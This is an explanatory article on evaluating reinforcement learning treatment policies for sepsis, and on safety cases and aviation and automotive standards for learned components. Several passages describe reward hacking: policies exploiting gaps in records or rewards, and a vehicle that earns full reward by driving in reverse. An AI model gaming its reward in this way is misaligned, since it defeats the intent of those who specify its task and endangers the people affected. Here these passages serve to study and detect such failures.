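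Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the formula given by Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, is

V = V̂(s) + [π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)] × (r - R̂(s, a))

where R̂ is the model's predicted reward for an action, V̂ is its prediction for the new policy and r is the reward that the patient actually got. Suppose the new policy always gives a drug that doctors give half the time. The model predicts a reward of 80 with the drug, but the true average is 90. Patients who didn't get the drug have a weight of 0 and contribute 80. Those who did have a weight of 2 and contribute 80 + 2 × 10 = 100 on average. The overall estimate is 90, which is correct although the model was wrong.

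The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities of the doctors' treatment choices are right. The weights still multiply over many steps, so much of the original variance remains if the model is poor.

All three methods assume that the records contain whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear exception. Its policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, while doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and less often still in the last ten hours. Families had sometimes decided, with the doctor, to stop aggressive treatment, but the data didn't include those decisions, and the reward depended only on the patient's final state. An estimator would tend to count such deaths as evidence that more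 vasopressor was needed.

### How withholding treatment can score well

Missing data can also make too little treatment look good. In an invented example, 1,000 patients, 800 mildly ill and 200 critical, each need one treatment decision. When their doctors decide, 95% of the mildly ill patients and 60% of the critical ones survive, or 88% overall. A new policy gives no drugs to anyone. The mildly ill patients would survive at the same rate, but only 20% of the critical ones would survive, so the policy's true survival rate is 80%.

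The doctors withheld drugs from 90% of the mild patients, so the records support a good estimate for them. They withheld drugs from only two critical patients, perhaps because both were already recovering, and both survived. Each of those two has a weight of 100, so together they represent all 200 critical patients. The estimate for the new policy is (760 + 200) / 1,000 = 96%, well above the doctors' 88%. If both had died, the estimate would have been 76%.

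If no critical patient had gone untreated, weighted importance sampling would have used only the mild patients and given an estimate of 95%. This is more likely over a long stay, because hardly any critical patient goes without drugs at every step.

A reward for survival does not correct the error. It penalises leaving a patient in shock untreated only through the deaths that would follow, and those deaths are missing from the records. Optimisation tends to exploit such gaps, as it exploits errors in a reward model.

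### The critics and the reply

A 2019 critique of the AI Clinician by Jeter and colleagues included a real example of this effect. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs at all had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimator discards every patient who received a drug, so the no-drug policy's estimate comes only from the healthiest patients. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

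The first part of the reply is correct, but it is also an admission that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' policy. The second part rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which the policy withholds treatment. It doesn't show that the patients whose doses happened to match the AI Clinician's were typical of the rest.

Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that they had restricted the policy to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had, so a match there multiplies a patient's weight by at least 20, and two such matches multiply it by at least 400.

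The two sides disagreed about several other points.

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The reward ignores short-term goals such as blood pressure | Trials have found that improving short-term measures can worsen survival |
| Four-hour steps are too coarse for rapid changes | They are coarse, but were a first compromise with the available data |
| The policy gives vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure | Nobody knows the best time to start, though the model may have learned some wrong decisions |
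| An attempt to reproduce the results raised doubts | The critics used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments |

The reply on reproduction is fair, since a different model on a narrower group can't show how the original behaves. The reply on the reward is also reasonable, since survival is what patients care about. But a reward that comes months after the decisions is hard to learn from.

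Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare in the same year. According to the summary of them in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained on a sparse final outcome will exploit whatever shortcuts the data allow, including quirks in how hospitals recorded the data. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who co-wrote the guidelines, also helped design the AI Clinician. They have said from the start that they had tested it only on past records and that it was not ready for clinical use.

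### Changing the reward and the time step

If an estimate reflects a real improvement in care, it should still hold when the set-up changes slightly, but often it doesn't. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that sepsis policies can change significantly with the reward, the time step, the input features and even the random seed.

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, turned this into a test, using ventilator settings for COVID-19 patients instead of sepsis treatment. Their reward combined short-term measures, such as oxygen levels, with final outcomes, such as death and length of stay. They trained policies under six weightings of the two parts and estimated each policy's value under the five weightings it had not been trained on.

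Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under their own reward, but 44% of those did poorly under the others. Even a policy that passed could be biased against one combination of high pressure and high oxygen that doctors might well need. Testing policies under the other rewards is easy and removes many fragile ones, but it can't reveal a harm that is missing from both the records and all six rewards.

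The time step affects what the policy can react to. If blood pressure collapses and recovers within four hours, a four-hour step may show only a moderate value. Shorter steps capture the collapse but increase the number of decisions, which reduces the effective sample size. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays, with a return of 100 for survival and 0 for death.

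Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall under the more stable of two training methods, but the pattern changed under the other. With the more stable method, the 95% intervals for 15 of the 16 selected policies include the doctors' value of 94.1. The study therefore gives good reason to question the usual four-hour step, but hardly any evidence that the policies are better than doctors.

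### Rewards from discharge notes and vital signs

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the reward itself by learning it from the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model scored each patient's course from 1 (death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline) to 5 (a good recovery). On 150 summaries, it agreed with three clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. A reward model then learned, through a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, to give higher returns to patients with higher scores.

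Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and how this gap related to patients' outcomes. They did not compare the policies' estimated returns, because each policy had learned from a different reward, and a return of 90 under one reward can't be compared with 80 under another. For the new policy, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, the strongest association among the policies they compared. The association with mortality was about the same as for a policy trained on survival alone.

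Larger gaps also went with higher doses, and doctors give higher doses to patients who are deteriorating, so a large gap may be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of poor recovery. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start but not for what happened later. Tan and colleagues rightly describe their results as associations.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models write the reward as a change in a potential, minus a cost for treatment:

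R = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) - λC(a)

Φ is high when the patient's measurements are recent and close to normal, and it decreases as the stay goes on. C grows with the dose, and λ sets its weight. Xu and colleagues argue that a reward for each stable step encourages a policy to keep patients stable without helping them recover, whereas a change in potential rewards only improvement.

In ordinary reward shaping, such a term is added to a reward for the real outcome. Here it replaces that reward, and survival is used only to check the result. The intermediate potentials cancel when summed over the stay, so the return depends only on the patient's condition at the start and end and on the doses in between. Two patients with the same start, end and doses get the same return even if one of them spent a day in shock. The reward also measures how normal a patient's readings are, not whether the patient survives,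 and Komorowski and colleagues had warned that bringing readings to normal may not be the best treatment.

On sepsis, the new policy had an estimated value of -12.4, against -54.5 for the doctors. Both values were calculated with a reward that another language model had written, so they are not survival figures. A policy trained on an older reward, based on organ failure, reached -13.1, and its confidence interval overlapped the new policy's.

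### Hazards defined by clinicians

Some checks don't need an estimated return. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) counts how often doctors and the AI Clinician made four hazardous decisions in 984,269 recorded situations. Expert clinicians defined the four decisions, and the research team included several of the AI Clinician's designers.

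| Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid despite very low blood pressure | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 53.8% |
| The maximum fluid dose despite signs of fluid overload | 37.4% |

Doctors made 21,489 decisions that Festor and colleagues had defined as hazardous, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy. The retrained policy would still have made 18,929 such decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors.

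The 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision was chosen by trial and error. If survival and death were still worth +100 and -100, the penalty equals a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival, because 0.15 × 200 = 30. Penalties add up, so seven hazardous decisions would subtract 210 points, more than the difference between survival and death. A limit on the number of hazardous decisions would avoid having to weigh them against survival in points.

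The estimated values in the same study show why a separate check is useful. They were 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the revised one and 0 for the doctors. On a scale from -100 to +100 with no discount, 99.5 would mean that one patient in 400 died, and 0 would mean that half did. Neither death rate is believable. The two policies were also scored with different rewards, as Festor and colleagues note, so the drop from 99.5 to 90 doesn't measure a loss in quality of care.

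Counting hazards can also mislead. When doctors make a "hazardous" decision more than half the time, the definition probably includes some deliberate choices. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the data probably still included some patients at the end of life. The list of hazards is also short, and Festor and colleagues mention giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure as one of many still to add.

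### Tests with doctors and patients

All the results so far are retrospective, so no doctor in these studies treated a patient on a policy's advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use such advice. Its system, which is not the AI Clinician, estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk.

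The evaluation began with past records. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients put the system's value 2.97 points above the doctors', but this average hid weaker results in the cases where doctors most need help. The system's value was 1.43 points below the doctors' among patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely, and 2.98 points below among those with abnormal readings in several organ systems. Neither deficit was statistically significant, but the system did significantly worse in both groups than in other patients.

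The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians written descriptions of up to six complex cases, for which five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw the system's recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a better dose close to it. Their improvement over physicians without advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). A second group, who saw only treatments to avoid, chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time.

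A policy's estimated value is a poor guide to what happens when doctors receive its advice. In a prospective, randomised experiment, physicians moved toward the system's exact plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good. This tendency could matter more on a busy ward. However, the experiment used paper cases, judged decisions against expert opinion, and did not affect any patient's outcome.

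Sepsis detection, a simpler task than recommending doses, has been studied in real patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a prospective study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, though the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The same review notes that another widely used sepsis alert caught only 33% of cases when outsiders tested it.

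*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, still describes most of the evidence on treatment as retrospective and calls for prospective studies focused on safety. A prospective trial would need about 6,600 patients in each group to have the usual 80% power to detect a fall in mortality from 22.5% under usual care to 20.5%.

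## What do safety standards ask of reinforcement learning?

A good estimate from hospital records, a perturbation test that finds no problems and a search that finds no crash each cover only part of what can go wrong. Before a system goes into use, someone has to judge whether all the evidence together is enough. In many safety-critical industries, engineers set out that judgement in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition of a safety case: a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

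The argument starts from one broad claim, for example that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in one city in daylight. Narrower claims support it: the engineers have found the hazards, a requirement limits each hazard, the trained car meets the requirements, and someone will notice if it stops meeting them. Each of these claims needs evidence. If the company wants the car to drive at night or in another city, it has to make the argument again.

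The reward belongs in the middle of this chain, where a requirement written in words becomes a number that training maximises. An error in that step can make even a careful hazard analysis ineffective.

### A delivery vehicle, from hazard to log

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning and work through an example. A small simulated vehicle has to carry goods to a destination, with an obstacle and several unsafe zones placed at random. It has 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. For collisions, the chain has five links:

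1. Hazard. A collision ends the mission, and the operators take a risk when they retrieve a damaged vehicle.
2. Requirement. The vehicle collides on at most 10% of missions.
3. Reward. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the destination and loses 10 for a collision.
4. Test. The developers run 1,000 random missions. A separate team, whose plan the developers haven't seen, runs another 500, plus 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.
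5. Monitoring. In service, a log records the sequence of actions before each collision. If the log shows a recurring fault, the developers can add a shield, which replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe.

Two more requirements are that the vehicle must arrive before the energy runs out and must spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, where it loses 0.1 per step. The separate team also built a simplified Markov model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and used it to calculate the same rates.

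| | Requirement | Developers' test | Separate team, random starts | Separate team, near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that arrive | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones (average) | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed both random tests but failed two of the three requirements when the vehicle started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the training and test plans instead of deploying the vehicle.

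The arrival rate of 60.2% over 1,000 missions passes the 60% threshold, but its 95% interval is about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could be below 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be due to chance. The 20-step limit applies to every mission, but the tests report only the average number of steps, so they don't show that every mission met it.

### Comparing the reward with the requirements

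A safety case for this vehicle should also show that the reward matches the requirements, which simple arithmetic can check. Suppose the vehicle earns 1 per metre of progress and the destination is 2 metres away. Ignoring the unsafe zones and any discount, arriving returns 2, crashing halfway returns 1 - 10 = -9, and standing still returns 0. Setting off has a higher expected return than standing still as long as fewer than 2 in 11 missions, or about 18%, end in a collision. The requirement allows only 10%, and the collision penalty would have to be 19 instead of 10 to match it. The trained policy's collision rate was below both figures, so the tests did not reveal the mismatch.

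The penalty for unsafe zones has a different fault. A policy that spends 15 steps in them on every mission loses 1.5 on average. A policy that spends no steps in them on half its missions and 30 on the other half loses the same average amount, even though it breaks the limit on every 30-step mission.

The reward also has no penalty for running out of energy. To encourage exploration, training missions could last 500 steps, so a vehicle that arrived after 400 steps was rewarded for a mission that would have failed in use. In the developers' test, the vehicle arrived in 60.2% of missions and collided in 7.6%, so it ran out of energy in roughly a third. Poor learning may explain much of this, but an assessor would want to know how much.

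The published formulas also appear to contain two errors. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so a collision would increase the vehicle's reward, and the formal version of the arrival requirement uses the code for a collision. The text and results suggest that the researchers ran the versions they intended. In a real safety case, the assessor would need to check the program that ran as well as the documented formulas.

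### What the aviation documents cover

Aviation has the most developed guidance on learned components, but most of it is about supervised learning.

| Document | Date and status | Kinds of learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | 2024, early guidance | Mainly supervised, some unsupervised |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025, proposed specifications | Supervised and unsupervised |
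| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 2026, draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, Issue 1 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised only |

In Issue 02, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, introduces learning assurance. This means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. Aviation components are graded by how much harm a failure could do, with A for the most severe. EASA will at first accept supervised models only at level C or below and unsupervised ones only at level D. It leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue.

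NPA 2025-07 is a step closer to binding rules. EASA published it on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and presents it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

The draft of Issue 03 does include reinforcement learning, along with applications that don't require a human to be present. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August and still calls the issue "Proposed" in a conference paper for a September meeting (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an outside summary of the opening chapters, the draft emphasizes correct and representative training data or scenarios and stating exactly which conditions the system can handle. Scenarios suit reinforcement learning better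 than fixed datasets do, but good scenarios don't make up for a bad reward.

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983, numbered ED-324 in Europe. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, at level C or below. A second issue is to add reinforcement learning. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists publication for the end of December and a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning for 30 June 2027. A manufacturer seeking to certify a policy today therefore has only draft guidance.

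A NASA report on evidence for certifying learned aircraft components also deals mainly with fixed networks trained by supervised learning.

### Road vehicles

The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed brake sensor. But a car trained with a poor reward function can be dangerous even when every part works. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is more relevant because it covers hazards that arise without a fault, when a function's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. An example is a car that passes cyclists too closely because its reward function had no penalty for doing so.

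ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600, first published in 2020, focuses on the safety case for autonomous vehicles. It lists subjects that the safety case should cover but doesn't prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. The manufacturer of a car trained by reinforcement learning would have to explain in the safety case why the reward used in training leads to acceptable driving.

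### Evidence about data and accuracy

The original AMLAS method assesses training data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For a model that detects skin cancer, for example, at least three experts might check each label. Reinforcement learning usually has no such dataset to inspect beforehand, because the policy generates its data as it trains. Imrie and colleagues apply the four properties to the simulator and replace the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.

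Evidence of coverage is harder to keep valid because the reward influences where the policy goes. Suppose a car spends 200,000 of its million training steps on wet roads. The designers then raise the penalty for skidding and retrain the car with the same simulator and training plan. The car learns to take dry routes and spends only 10,000 steps on wet roads, so a coverage report written before the change no longer describes the training data. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between reward design and data requirements to future work.

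Held-out accuracy has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning either. An X-ray has a correct label, but whether braking was right depends on what happens next, so testers have to judge whole sequences. The nearest substitute is the return on new trips. A high return shows that the policy can earn its reward in new conditions, but if the reward penalises crashes too lightly, a policy that generalises well will take the same bad risks on new roads. Optimising a policy against a learned reward adds to this problem, as discussed earlier. EASA's definition of learning assurance requires the component to meet its requirements, which could cover a check of the reward, but the definition doesn't explicitly include one.

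### Frameworks for reinforcement learning

The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, addresses the reward at several stages. Engineers first identify requirements, such as staying out of unsafe zones, that conflict with the main goal, because these conflicts force a trade-off in the reward. They may train candidates with different rewards, and they choose among the candidates by testing them against the requirements rather than by return. They record the reward and any separate cost function in the development log. The verification team then looks for reward hacking. For example, a vehicle that always drives in reverse might earn full reward while endangering its cargo. The search for reward hacking continues after deployment.

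Imrie and colleagues have demonstrated the method only on the simulated vehicle and plan to try it on a physical robot. They also describe a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar and colleagues for a learned component on a physical research car, the Quanser QCar. Sivakumar and colleagues applied only three of the AMLAS stages, after the component had been built, so their case doesn't test whether the method improves a design.

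*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a set of 17 questions grouped under three goals and ten subgoals. It uses questions because a conventional safety case can encourage engineers to confirm what they already believe. The subgoals include varied training scenarios, automatic overrides and analysis after a failure. None of the subgoals mentions the reward, which seems a serious omission, although a question about risk-aware training could lead engineers to examine it.

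Two of the researchers and one outside expert answered the questions for their own projects, which involved drones and small ground vehicles. One of the researchers had no complete answer when asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, and assumed that a detector would already be on board. The published table still marks this answer with a tick. The questions exposed a gap, but someone independent would have to judge the answers before they could count as evidence.

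*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US Army, covers the reward more directly, with a separate step before training for reward functions, cost functions and safety requirements. For hazard analysis it uses *RL-STPA*, which divides the policy's task into subtasks and looks for four kinds of unsafe action. For a car's brakes, these would be failing to brake, braking when it is dangerous, braking too early or too late, and releasing the brakes too soon. A team could use such a list to find trajectories for the loophole check described earlier.

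In the drone navigation example, the success rate was 100% in normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%. The slides list a better reward as another possible remedy, but the size of this improvement suggests that the main fault was in the training conditions. *RL-STPA* offers no formal guarantees, and engineers still have to choose the subtasks by hand.

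### Should regulators examine the reward?

One can argue that a regulator should ignore the reward and judge only the frozen policy, meaning the policy as it stands when training ends. Passengers' safety depends on what the car does, so two cars that behave identically are equally safe, whatever rewards produced them. A flawed reward can also produce a policy that drives well, as the CARLA results showed. SAE International and EUROCAE take a similar view of supervised models. They treat a deployed model as software that either qualifies or doesn't, and they judge its safety by its performance against set thresholds. Judging only the policy also prevents a developer from using a well-designed reward to excuse a bad test result.

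The usual reply is that behaviour tests can't cover rare conditions, because showing a very low failure rate takes too many runs to be practical. A regulator who tested the drone only in calm air would have found no fault with it. But a behaviour test in wind, not an examination of the reward, revealed the weakness, so the example mainly supports better testing.

A stronger reason to examine the reward is that it helps testers decide where to look. If a driving reward penalizes a collision no more heavily than a few seconds of delay, they should concentrate on situations in which hitting something saves time. When the developer retrains the policy, the new version needs its own behaviour tests, but a reward that has passed its checks can be reused if the task and conditions haven't changed. Approval should still depend on how the frozen policy behaves, since a policy can fail even if it was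 trained on a correct reward.

The reward can also affect safety after training ends. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes a frozen policy that recommends instructions for aircraft while a human controller decides whether to issue them. A second network estimates expected future reward, and the controller and the monitoring system can use this estimate as a sign of confidence. If the reward leaves out a hazard, the estimate may stay high while that hazard develops. A regulator who had tested only the policy's recommendations could not know which hazards the estimate misses.
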